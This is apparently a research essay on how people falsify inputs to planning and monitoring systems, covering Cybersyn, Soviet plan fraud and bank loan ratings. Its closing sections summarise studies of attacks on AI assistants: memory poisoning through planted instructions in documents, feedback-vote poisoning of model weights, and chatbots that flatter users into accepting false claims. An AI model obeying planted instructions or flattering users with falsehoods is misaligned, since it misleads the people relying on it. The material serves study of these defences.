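Whether the lie is noticed depends heavily on its timing. If the manager declares the true capability at first and lowers it to 650,000 a year later, productivity jumps overnight from 0.75 to 0.92 and latency drops from 0.80 to 0.65. Cyberstride would classify both changes as steps within a few days, and somebody would ask what had happened.

If the capacity figure is false from the first day, every productivity ratio the program calculates for the plant is too high by the same factor, 800,000/650,000, or about 1.23. The ratio stays at 0.92, and "no change" is the correct verdict. The program can still detect real changes. If output falls by a tenth, the true ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.675 and the false one from 0.92 to 0.83, which is also a tenth. Everyday noise is larger by the same factor, so the fall stands out about as clearly as it would in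 the true ratio. The program would go on giving useful warnings about this plant for years without anyone having cause to suspect the capacity figure.

Beer accepted that the numbers for capability and potentiality would be rough. He expected "severe arguments" over them but thought that good research could bring people to agree. Nobody could then change the numbers arbitrarily, which was what mattered, because the information came from changes in the ratios over time. This is a fair defence of using the ratios as a warning system, but someone comparing two plants, or deciding which should get a new furnace, needs the levels to be right.

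To maintain the lie, the manager has to keep actual output below 650,000 tons, even in a year when orders are plentiful and the machines run well. A plant cannot exceed its own capability, so a productivity above 1 would show that the stored figure was too low.

### Beer's answer, and what it leaves out

In a 1973 lecture, Beer answered the objection that "corrupt inputs" would undermine such a system by saying that computers can test live inputs for plausibility. Cyberstride's first stage was such a test. It would have caught the error if a clerk typed 6,000 for 600, and probably also figures that a manager had invented carelessly.

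But the plausibility test covered only the figures that arrived by telex, and the program looked up capability separately. Dividing a true and plausible output by a false capability gives a false ratio, and checking the output won't reveal the error. The test also took its standard from the plant's own record. If a manager ran the plant slowly while the engineers were collecting the first sixty values, the program would treat slow running as normal.

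The real defence against a false capability was the engineers who visited each enterprise, decided which quantities to monitor and set the acceptable range for each. An engineer who timed the machines might well have noticed that a plant with a declared limit of 650,000 tons could make 800,000. But Beer had instructed the teams to enlist the help of the people who worked in the plant and to get their agreement on the measures, which would be used to judge those same people's results. He had good reason to involve them, because they knew the plant best. Medina quotes him as saying that "there is no-one better qualified to model a plant" than someone who has spent a working life in it.

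Sources disagree about how much say workers had in choosing the measures. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on Medina's book, concludes that ordinary workers had little to do with it and that Beer's claims to the contrary were "just talk". Beer himself complained that some of his professionals condescended to workers and did not consult them in the intended spirit. If workers did have little say, they had less chance to distort the figures, but the engineers were also less likely to hear from the shop floor that the manager's number was wrong.

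Beer wanted to avoid creating a bureaucracy, so he intended Cyberstride to discard the data once it had extracted the signals. Anyone who later suspected the plant of lying would have had no old figures to examine. In practice the team arranged to keep the data for the time being, but only to compare them with the government's budget plan.

Shalizi argues that the whole system's value depended on people entering information honestly, and that managers might fudge the figures to hide problems, exaggerate their difficulties or get easier goals. In the plant above, they would do this by reporting too much output, too little output and too little capability, respectively. Shalizi observes that Medina's history does not mention the issue and suggests that it may not have occurred to anyone. That suggestion goes too far, given Beer's remark about corrupt managers and his 1973 reply. But in both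 cases Beer's remedy was to test incoming figures automatically, and his tests could not detect a lie that was already in the list.

### Would anyone have bothered to lie?

The lack of recorded misreporting counts only slightly in the system's favour. Shalizi adds that honesty would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important, but for most of its short life it was not important enough to make misreporting worthwhile. Medina reports that processing delays on the first computer exceeded 48 hours before the team moved to a machine in less demand. In May 1972 it took a week to process eight series of figures, though by July the program was routinely handling thirty. Warnings meant to arrive before a problem became serious often came too late to be useful, and busy managers had little reason to send figures promptly, let alone falsify them. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before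 anyone could see how managers would behave once their careers depended on it.

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike and threw the country into a state of emergency. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct trucks, fuel and raw materials to the places that most needed them. Medina writes that Beer estimated the network carried 2,000 messages a day. People read the messages and made the decisions, and Shalizi points out that the effort seems to have made no use of Cyberstride.

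Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure how much it helped. The strike cut industrial output by roughly 9%. Edwards used monthly data for twenty sectors and a model of how much the loss of trucks should have hurt each one. The four sectors the government prioritized did better than the model predicted, by an average of 17 index points. About one in ten random choices of sectors would have shown as large an advantage over the rest, so the result could be due to chance. The benefit was also concentrated where the state owned the firms, supply chains were simple and the army helped with distribution. In food and beverages, where coordination was most needed, priority status gave no measurable protection.

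Even a modest benefit would have given managers a motive to misreport. When an office hands out scarce fuel according to need, a plant that overstates its shortage moves up the queue. As in the capacity example, the manager gains by making the plant seem weaker than it is. Nothing in the accounts of the strike indicates that managers did this, but with 2,000 messages a day it would have been hard to tell.

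### The ratchet as a learning rule

The ratchet effect, which Taylor described on the shop floor, was built into Soviet planning and gave managers a reason to keep plants below capacity year after year. Susan Linz explains in *Ratchet Effect* that Soviet managers received a bonus worth 40 to 60% of their monthly salary for meeting the annual plan's output target, and more for exceeding it. But planners set each year's target "from the achieved level", estimating what a plant could do from what it had done, plus an allowance for improvement. A higher target brought no matching increase in materials.

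The target in such a system is the planner's estimate of the plant, and a simple version of the rule for updating it is

next target = (1 − λ) × old target + λ × last output

The target moves a fraction λ of the way towards the plant's actual output, just as head office's capacity estimate moved a tenth of the way towards each report. If the old target is 1,000, the plant makes 1,100 and λ is 0.5, the next target is 1,050.

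Suppose the manager earns one rouble for each unit above the target and loses one for each unit below it. One extra unit this year brings in a rouble. It also raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, the one after by 0.125 and so on, and each increase costs the manager that fraction of a rouble. Suppose too that the manager values a rouble next year at 0.9 of a rouble now. In today's money the losses are

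0.45 + 0.2025 + 0.0911 + … = 0.45 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.82

So 82% of the bonus for the extra unit disappears in later years, and the unit is really worth only about 18% of what the scheme appears to pay. With a yearly discount factor δ, the general formula for the share that survives is

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − λ))

| Weight on last year's output (λ) | What an extra unit is worth, as a share of its bonus | Years to learn 90% of a real change |
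|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 22 |

Managers have the strongest reason to withhold the information when the planner learns quickly. Slowing the learning by reducing λ to 0.1 roughly triples the reward for an extra unit, but the planner then takes 22 years to catch up with a new machine. A long memory slows down a manipulator, and here it also reduces what the manager can gain from manipulation, but in both cases the planner learns more slowly.

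How much a manager loses to the ratchet also depends on how long they plan to stay. A manager who will leave after next year's bonus loses only 0.45 of a rouble on the extra unit, keeping 55% of its value, and one in their last year loses nothing. The ratchet takes the most from managers who expect to stay, who are also the ones likely to know the plant best.

With an incentive of 18%, a plant can still produce well over 18% of its capacity, because how much the manager holds back depends on how hard the last units are to produce. The economist Martin Weitzman set this out in a 1980 model in which the planner follows the updating rule mechanically and the manager knows it. The manager keeps raising output until the effort of one more unit outweighs the part of its bonus that remains after the ratchet. Suppose the bonus is 10 roubles a unit. The first 900 units take no extra effort, but after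 that each takes effort worth 0.10 roubles more than the one before, so the 1,000th takes effort worth 10 roubles. Without a ratchet, the manager would make 1,000 units. With the ratchet, an extra unit is worth only 1.82 roubles to the manager, who stops at 918. The target gradually settles at 918 too, and the planner concludes that this is what the plant can do.

Every figure in this example is true, but Soviet managers also used other methods. Linz describes them ordering more inputs than they needed, saving materials for a later target or trading them unofficially, and making extra goods they never reported. They constantly asked for investment, because new capacity did not count towards the plan until a state committee certified it, and by then the next project was usually under way. Some also falsified their accounts. In the 1980s the government lengthened the plan period to five years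 to relieve the pressure, but annual targets still largely determined the bonus, and the ratchet effect persisted.

Cyberstride set no targets, but its design created a weaker ratchet effect. It learned each plant's normal level from the plant's own record. If a plant that usually ran at 0.75 had a good month at 0.85, the program would register a step up and take 0.85 as the new normal. When the plant returned to 0.75, the program would register a step down and issue a warning. Beer intended the plant to have time to deal with a warning before anyone else heard of it, but in practice, as Shalizi relates from Medina's book, the staff alerted the plant, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. A manager who understood this would have had good reason to avoid a temporary rise in the plant's figures.

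### Managers who don't hide, and planners who expect them to

*The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) challenges, as a general rule, Weitzman's result that managers always hold back some capacity. In the paper's model, managers receive a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it, and they understate capacity only under certain conditions.

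A fixed bonus could change the manager's behaviour. Suppose the target is 1,000 units and the plant can only just make that many. A manager who stops at 918 will have an easier target next year but will lose the whole of this year's bonus. If the bonus is worth half a month's salary every month, running the plant at full capacity may be the better choice. According to Linz, Soviet targets were typically high for a plant's resources and capacity, so many managers may have been in this position. If so, their output would have been a fair measure of what their plants could do.

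Bain and colleagues also found that planners can use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast average capacity is growing. The numbers from Weitzman's model illustrate how a planner could learn growth without learning the level. Suppose better equipment lets the plant make 50 more units a year for the same effort. The manager who stopped at 918 now stops at 968, and at 1,018 the year after. The planner's figure for the level is 82 units too low every year, but the growth figure of 50 is right. The example supports Beer's view that movements matter more than levels, provided the manager hides the same amount each time.

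The planner in these examples is also naive. After decades of dealing with managers who hold back, a real planner would presumably expect it. Roland and Szafarz (1990) objected that earlier models assumed a crude planner who merely adjusts to past output. They compared this "adaptive" planner with a "rational" one, who uses everything known about the manager's incentives. They considered four cases, because the manager may be right or wrong about which kind of planner is in charge. Roland and Szafarz found that whether the ratchet effect appears at all depends strongly on what one assumes about the planner's expectations.

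In the plant example, a planner who knew the manager's costs could work out that 82 units were missing and add them back before updating the target. The estimate would then settle at the true figure of 1,000. But the manager would still stop at 918, leaving the 82 units unmade, because making one more unit would still raise later targets by the same amount. Bonus schemes that reward honest forecasts are designed to recover that lost output.

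To add the 82 units back, the planner must also know how much effort the last units take, which the manager knows and has no reason to share. The correction is right only for managers who hold back. If an honest manager runs the plant at full capacity and reports 1,000, the planner will read that as 1,082 and move the target towards a figure the plant cannot reach.

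## Do people who distrust a system really feed it altered inputs?

To correct for managers who hold back, a planner needs to know how many people misreport and what they hope to gain. The best evidence comes from a bank's computer logs, Soviet archives and an online bargaining game. These sources contain a lot of misreporting, mostly by people who profited from it, but very little of it clearly began with doubts about the system's conclusions.

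### Loan officers and a cut-off score

A large European bank let a computer program decide which consumer loans to refuse. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) analysed all 242,011 applications that the bank's 5,634 loan officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. An officer typed in the customer's details, including income, living costs, assets and debts, and the program returned a rating from 1 (the best) to 24. The program rejected any application rated worse than a fixed cut-off. The officer could not overrule the rejection but could change the figures and ask for another rating.

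Officers had good reason to try, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary that depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the customers repaid. Getting a loan accepted earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one notch. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but nobody checked every loan before it was granted. The official systems kept only the last attempt at a rating, but most officers did not know that a little-used risk-management system stored every attempt. Berg and colleagues studied 442,255 attempts from that system.

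In one case from May 2009, a customer with debts of €23,000 and an income of €1,900 a month wanted to borrow €4,000. The rating came back as 12, one notch short of the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then rejected it by hand and changed the debts to €19,000. When the rating failed again, the officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

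Berg and colleagues used a rule change to measure how common this was. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Before the change, officers made an average of 2.09 attempts on applications that first scored 14, which just passed, and 3.23 on those that first scored 15. Afterwards the jump moved to the new cut-off, with 1.93 attempts for a first score of 11 and 2.76 for 12. The number of attempts hardly changed for applications that passed under both cut-offs.

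Extra attempts might be honest, since an officer whose application fails has a reason to look for typing errors. Berg and colleagues used later defaults to test this. If the new figures were more accurate, a loan that reached a rating of 11 on the fifth attempt should default about as often as any other loan rated 11.

| Loans | Defaults within a year, one or two attempts | Defaults within a year, more than two attempts |
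|---|---|---|
| Rated 14, the cut-off until December 2008 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Rated 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |
| All ratings, until December 2008 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| All ratings, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |

Within individual ratings, the difference was statistically significant only at the cut-off, where an extra attempt could turn a refusal into a loan. The customer's first rating predicted default, but the later change in the rating did not. Defaults were also more common when the officer made the attempts in quick succession, and when the changes reduced the customer's reported debts or costs. Officers could leave out some debts but needed a document to prove extra income, so much of the manipulation may have been selective reporting.

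Some officers may have distrusted the rating, and the jump at the cut-off can't rule this out, because an officer who believed a customer was sound would also leave the figures alone until the program refused the loan. Other findings point to the bonus as the motive. Officers made more attempts on larger loans, which earned them larger fees. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, found that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. An annual bonus explains that timing, whereas distrust of the program would not be expected to rise late in the year. If some officers thought they could judge customers better than the program, the defaults suggest that on average they were wrong.

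The published study estimates that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It describes manipulation as widespread among the officers.

Neither version shows that the rating program learned from the false figures. Each officer wanted one loan approved, much as parents who buy books want one school place. The harm could spread if the bank later re-estimated the program from the final records. Those records would list the customer with debts of €23,000 as having debts of €10,000, and if that customer defaulted, the program would learn that moderate debts were riskier than they are.

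### Soviet managers who reported too much

Unlike a loan officer, who could alter a figure alone, a Soviet manager who reported making goods that didn't exist usually needed help, because the customer waiting for them would notice. Russians called these fictional goods *pripiski*, or "add-ons". In *Forging Success* (2010), the economist Mark Harrison studied them using court and Communist Party records that the Soviet authorities had kept secret.

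Harrison's court records come from a crackdown on false accounting. A secret decree of July 1946 demanded tougher action, and courts held 160 trials over the following months. Officials summarised 59 of them for Moscow. The second set of records comes from party investigators, who examined 101 complaints of false accounting dating from 1943 to 1962 and upheld 88. The frauds were large, with false figures covering an average of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases where Harrison could calculate the size.

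Some factories reported goods as finished before they had made them. A tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August plan, but it did not complete that plan until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to make, but on 2 October it reported completing 100.3% of the plan. The provincial party secretary knew and told the director to catch up quietly. Then the factory won third prize in a national competition. Its workers, who knew they had not earned it, began to grumble, and this probably exposed the scheme.

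Others passed off unfinished or substandard goods. In the last days of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete even though they lacked things like floors, plastering, water and heating, and some had no roof.

The most elaborate schemes were in farming. In November 1960, collective farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine sold the state 2,000 tons of potatoes on paper, at 340 roubles a ton, and promised to deliver them in spring. In spring the farms had no potatoes to send, so they bought the missing crop back at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. They lost 720,000 roubles, but their records showed that they had met the plan, and the state office's records showed 2,000 tons bought and resold.

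In another district, officials who were short of dairy products for the 1958 plan sent farm agents to buy them from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold them to the state as new produce. This was a staged event, since the state received real products. An inspector who weighed every delivery would have found nothing wrong, although the same goods had counted towards the plan twice.

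#### Who noticed, and what happened next

These schemes took several people, with an average of three defendants per trial and five offenders per party investigation. Harrison argues that fraud was easiest to hide in a group of moderate size, large enough to include the people who had to vouch for one another but small enough to keep a secret. Only six of the 59 trials had three to five defendants, while 37 had one or two, and he takes this as a sign that medium-sized groups usually escaped. The party files support this less clearly, because 34 of their cases involved three to five offenders.

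Insiders who reported fraud were important in detecting it, though they were often accusing their own bosses and could expect retaliation. Punishment depended on the political climate at the time. In the first four months of the crackdown, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people they tried. Most of those convicted went to prison, and four people were sentenced to death. The party cases involved much larger losses, but four out of five ended in reassignment or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and the penalty the party accepted.

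The files cannot show how common false accounting was, because they contain only frauds that somebody detected and thought worth pursuing. Former Soviet officials told earlier interviewers that small falsifications were widespread and large ones rare. Harrison estimates that minor offences outnumbered the recorded ones at least a hundredfold. He bases this partly on a review of scientific misconduct, in which 2% of scientists admitted fabricating data and 34% admitted lesser malpractice. The multiple is therefore only a rough guess about Soviet factories. If most of the lies were small, a program such as Cyberstride would have accepted them as plausible.

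#### Overstated output and understated capacity

A manager who overstates output creates a shortage that somebody may notice, such as missing potatoes or a flat without a roof. Understating capacity creates no such shortage, because every ton in the report exists and reaches its buyer. The planner just doesn't know about some of the plant's machines, land or workers.

Harrison's files contain a few cases of managers understating capacity. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which made its yield per acre look better. Such hidden reserves were the rarest type of fraud in the party files, and Harrison suggests this may be because they worked. In every such case the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider's complaint about corruption, nepotism or some other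 abuse exposed the reserves. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence that few managers understated capacity.

The same manager could have reasons to do both, since the bonus was a reason to claim success this year, but the ratchet effect made it risky to claim too much. In the 16 party cases that record the claimed figure, no manager reported less than 100% of the plan, and the median claim was 100.9%, so even managers who invented output usually claimed just enough to meet the plan. A planner who collected these reports would see many plants finishing almost exactly on target, and could wrongly conclude that the targets matched what the plants could do.

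#### Loyal liars

Most of these managers had plenty to gain. The private benefit, usually bonuses for meeting the plan, averaged nearly 80,000 roubles per trial and more than 170,000 per party case, when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 roubles. Performance pay is also associated with false accounting in market economies. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6% of firms that paid senior executives no performance-related element had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5% of firms where that element made up more than half of executive pay. Firms that pay this way may differ in other respects, so the survey does not prove that the pay caused the fraud.

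But Harrison also describes managers who lied "for the good of the cause", because they saw no other way to keep promises or protect their farm or ministry. Some targets were impossible to meet without damage. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, made spectacular promises. His officials slaughtered livestock en masse, counted the same meat several times and included future deliveries. The scheme collapsed in January 1961 and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that meeting the plan honestly would have done more harm than the false figures did, because it would have required even more slaughter.

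Officials who falsified figures because the plan was absurd did distrust the system's conclusions, but their figures supported those conclusions. Their reports of success gave Moscow evidence that its targets were realistic, when an honest report of failure might have led somebody to lower them. Asimov's chief programmer altered the data to make the machine's answers better, whereas these officials left the error in place and escaped the blame for it.

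### A bargaining game with an AI in training

Archives and bank logs record what people did, but rarely why. In an experiment, researchers can give otherwise similar people different information and see whether their behaviour changes. Lauren Treiman, a doctoral student at Washington University in St. Louis, and two colleagues did this using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

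In the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 participants gave usable data. Each received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half labelled as coming from another person and half as coming from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The trainers rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other group did, but treated fair offers the same way.

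The reported test statistics imply that the two groups differed by about 0.36 standard deviations, a modest gap. Participants lost very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so anyone who turned down $3 gave up a one-in-24 chance of 15 cents, or about six-tenths of a cent on average.

People might have rejected low offers to get better ones from the AI later. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 who learned that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 who expected to meet it themselves. Both groups did so more often than the 101 who were not training anything, and the gaps, at 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, were larger than in the first experiment. WashU TRIADS's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes a further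 version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI, and the trainers still rejected more unfair offers.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extends these results in five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The researchers also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI earlier still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not.

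Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. The finding also casts doubt on the idea that people chose each answer for its effect on the AI, because someone with that aim should stop when the training stops. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experiment may have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers, and the researchers did not ask about motives. In the 2023 experiments, the trainers, unlike the control group, also saw a webcam symbol throughout, so some may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

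#### Did people work out what the AI would learn?

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this more directly in three later experiments. Here the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them, and some participants expected to make offers to it themselves in a later session.

This reverses the advantage of rejecting low offers. Suppose a participant plans to offer the AI $2 and keep $8. The plan succeeds only if the AI has learned to accept $2. A selfish participant who thought this through would therefore accept every offer now, which brings in money immediately and trains the AI to accept low offers later.

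Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on calculation. Some may have calculated and still preferred an AI that would reject unfair offers, but they clearly were not maximising their own winnings.

For a plant's monitoring system, the experiments imply that telling people their inputs will train a program can change those inputs, even if nobody plans to deceive it. But the experiments do not show people correcting a conclusion they distrusted, because the AI had not reached one. They also do not fit the other two motives, personal gain and hostility, very well. The participants who trained an AI for strangers had nothing to gain, and wanting an AI to be fair is not hostility to it. Treiman and colleagues left for future work the question of whether people would train an AI to agree with their own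 beliefs.

### Spoiling the data in protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose online movement whose supporters openly want to feed future AI models bad information to make them less useful. Some propose flooding the internet with misleading AI-written text, and others discuss uploading deliberately corrupted material. One argument is that unreliable models would discourage companies from copying creative work without permission or building ever larger systems.

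Artists have a more targeted tool called Nightshade, which makes barely noticeable changes to an image so that it is harder for an AI system to learn from. An illustrator who uses it may object to AI models in general, or may only want companies to leave the illustrator's own pictures alone. The second motive is closer to that of Timothy Connor, who misled Waze to get traffic off his street.

TechRadar doesn't report how many people are taking part or any measured damage to a commercial model. It says that AI companies filter and clean their data before training, and that specialised systems in hospitals or banks may be more exposed because they learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The movement is therefore good evidence that some people want to corrupt what AI systems learn, but it doesn't show that many people have tried or that anyone has succeeded.

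In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The users' motives are hard to establish, since people who do this may dislike the company, share the opinions or find it funny.

### An experiment that would isolate distrust

The loan officers wanted bonuses, most of the Soviet managers wanted bonuses or promotion, and the Zara managers who inflated their requests wanted stock to sell. In each case, the people with a reason to doubt the system also gained by altering its inputs. To isolate the effect of distrust, researchers would have to make people doubt a conclusion while giving them nothing to gain from changing it.

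The plant example could serve as the experiment. One participant runs a simulated plant at full speed for twenty days and sees it make about 900 units a day. A program then displays its estimate of the plant's capacity. A second participant will place an order based on that estimate and lose money if it is wrong. The first participant types in the output for the next ten days, which is again about 900 units a day, and receives the same fee whatever happens.

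The researchers would randomly show half the participants a correct estimate of 900 and the other half a wrong one of 1,000. Within each half, they would randomly tell some that the program learns from their reports and the rest that it is fixed and only stores them. Honest participants would type about 900 in all four groups. Those trying to correct the program would type a much lower number, perhaps 500, but only if the estimate was wrong and they had been told the program learns. Careless typing should be equally common in every group, so it would cancel out of the comparison.

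If the effect were as large as in Treiman's first experiment, the study would need about 240 people in each group, or roughly 970 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Two more groups could test the other motives. One group would see the correct estimate and earn more if it fell. The other would get a flat fee but learn that the program was about to take over part of their work.

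The direction of the false reports would help tell the motives apart. Someone who wants to correct the estimate has no reason to push it below 900, but someone who earns more when it falls will keep pushing it down. A hostile participant would move it away from the truth in either direction.

A bank could run a version with real stakes. Each loan officer would privately record how likely a customer was to repay before seeing the program's rating. The bank would pay officers a flat salary in some randomly chosen branches, keep the volume bonus in the others, and store every attempt as before. Berg and colleagues had the attempts and the defaults but not the officers' own estimates. With those, researchers could see whether officers on a flat salary still altered a customer's debts when they disagreed with the rating, and could use the defaults to check how often those officers were right.

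## Can users of today's AI models change what those models believe?

In the experiment proposed above, researchers would tell some participants that the program learns from what they type and others that it does not. People who use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can seldom tell which applies to them. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set during training and which normally stay fixed while people use the model. They also depend on the text in each request, including the question, the conversation so far and any notes the product adds. A user can change the model's answers immediately through that text, and may also change them later through the weights if the developers train the model again.

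Suppose head office replaces its capacity program with an assistant of this kind, which both its staff and the plant managers use. A manager could try four ways to get the assistant to treat a 1,000-unit plant as an 800-unit plant.

| Route | What changes | How long the change lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The text in front of the model | Until the conversation ends | The people in that conversation |
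| Stored memory | Notes that the product adds to later conversations | Until someone deletes the note | Usually one user, or everyone who shares the memory |
| Ratings | The weights | Until later training reverses it | Everyone who uses the retrained model |
| Published text | The weights | Until later training reverses it | Everyone who uses any model trained on the text |

Whether a language model believes anything is open to philosophical debate. The researchers below measure whether a model's answers treat a claim as true, and in how many different settings.

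### Insisting in a single conversation

The manager could keep telling the assistant that the plant makes 800 units. How well this works depends heavily on the model, as Dutta, Datta and colleagues found in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025). They asked five models to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films, then asked each model to judge the statements without seeing the labels. Excluding "I don't know" answers, GPT-5 judged 98.9% of its own statements correctly, and DeepSeek's model, the weakest, 91.7%.

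Finally, the researchers posed as a film fan and described the two false scenes as their favourites. DeepSeek's model accepted 64.6% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 58.7%, often praising the fan's taste. GPT-5 accepted 13.3%, Grok 4 11.2% and Claude Opus 4 very few.

The wording of the questions also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, though only about 12% of the films have one. After one follow-up question, GPT-5 had confirmed such a scene in 67.9% of the films, even though it had rejected most of its own false scenes. Across twelve models, the follow-up raised the average confirmation rate from 41% to 53%.

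None of this changes the model's weights, so the model isn't learning. DeepSeek's model could label a scene false in one conversation and praise it in another. An argument with a chatbot has no effect on the model once the conversation ends, whereas a false report stayed in the old capacity program's estimate.

The researchers had no independent record of what happens in each film, so a model that changed its answer may sometimes have been right the second time. Films are also a low-stakes subject, but one of the researchers writes in Stuff that the group is extending the method to scientific literature and health claims.

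Any user can do this without technical skill, but they mostly mislead themselves. The manager could forward the assistant's answer to head office as though it were neutral advice, but anyone there who asked the same question in a new conversation would get an answer the manager hadn't influenced.

### False entries in a stored memory

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations. A memory system picks out facts from each conversation, stores them and includes them in later requests when they seem relevant. The model's weights still don't change, but a false note can affect answers as long as it is stored.

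Users can change what a model believes without intending to. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception to an assistant. They then counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on 1.6% of questions when it had the full earlier conversation, and on 40.2% when it had only the notes from a memory system called Mem0. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction.

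The effect was much larger on moral questions than on scientific and medical ones. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2% on the moral questions but only from 1.1% to 3.5% on the others. But in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), placing a wrong note before a factual question raised how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the note's answer from 24.3% to 52.3%.

Correct notes also had a strong effect. When a model had first answered a moral question wrongly, a note recording the user's correct view led it to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases. A manager can therefore use the memory either to correct the assistant or to mislead it.

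An outsider can also plant a note without using the assistant. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) added text to documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, so that an assistant reading the document for its user would store a false note about that user. GPT-5.5 stored the note in up to 99.8% of attempts. In one set of 200 attempts aimed at the assistant's later actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the note only 15 times. In one setup, where a separate program managed the memory, the researchers followed the attack from the document to a later conversation. The false note produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in 41% to 74% of those conversations, depending on the model.

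In the most recent test, published in November as *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a series of office, travel, banking and messaging jobs, using five memory systems in turn. They planted one instruction in something the agent read during the first job. The agent carried out a simple version of the instruction in 8% to 21% of the later jobs, depending on the memory system. After another AI model refined the wording for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

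Yang and colleagues also found that false entries could multiply. An agent that acts on a planted note may store a record of having done so, which makes the note's instruction look like established practice. The memory seems to hold two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same source. A program that treats several staged days as independent makes the same mistake.

A full memory offered some protection. In another test, Yang and colleagues loaded each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and then gave the agent a mixture of jobs. The planted instruction influenced at most about 5% of later jobs, and none with one system, because the memory held so many other notes that could be retrieved instead. Even so, with the most affected system, the instruction worked at least once in 45% of the runs. A running mean of many readings is harder to shift for a similar reason.

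A private memory confines the damage to one user, but developers are working on shared ones. Hasan and Vesal (2026), in *AIM*, argue that separate memories waste knowledge that could help other users, and propose a store with both private and shared parts. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that a shared memory would need defences against people who deliberately write misleading lessons, but does not test any.

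The plant manager is well placed to use this route, because managers send documents to head office as part of their job and staff there may well ask the assistant to read them. If the assistant also keeps one memory for the whole company, the manager may only need to tell it that the plant's limit is 800. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve long-term memories without verifying where they came from. A colleague who asks about the plant months later may therefore get the manager's figure without being told who supplied it.

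### Ratings that retrain the model for everyone

Chatbots often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some developers periodically use these votes to train the model to give more of the kinds of answers users liked. This training seems hard to abuse, because users can vote only on what the model has written.

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around that restriction. A user can phrase a request so that the model sometimes writes a false statement and sometimes an ordinary one, and then vote for the false one. After training on enough of these votes, the model also becomes more likely to make the false statement when it answers other people's questions.

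The researchers tried this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model with 7 billion weights. They invented an animal, the "wag", and trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker. They then gave it pairs of statements about wags and measured how often it rated the invented fact as more probable. It did so in 5% of pairs before training and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's requests also included the question that later users would ask, the figure was 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the attack.

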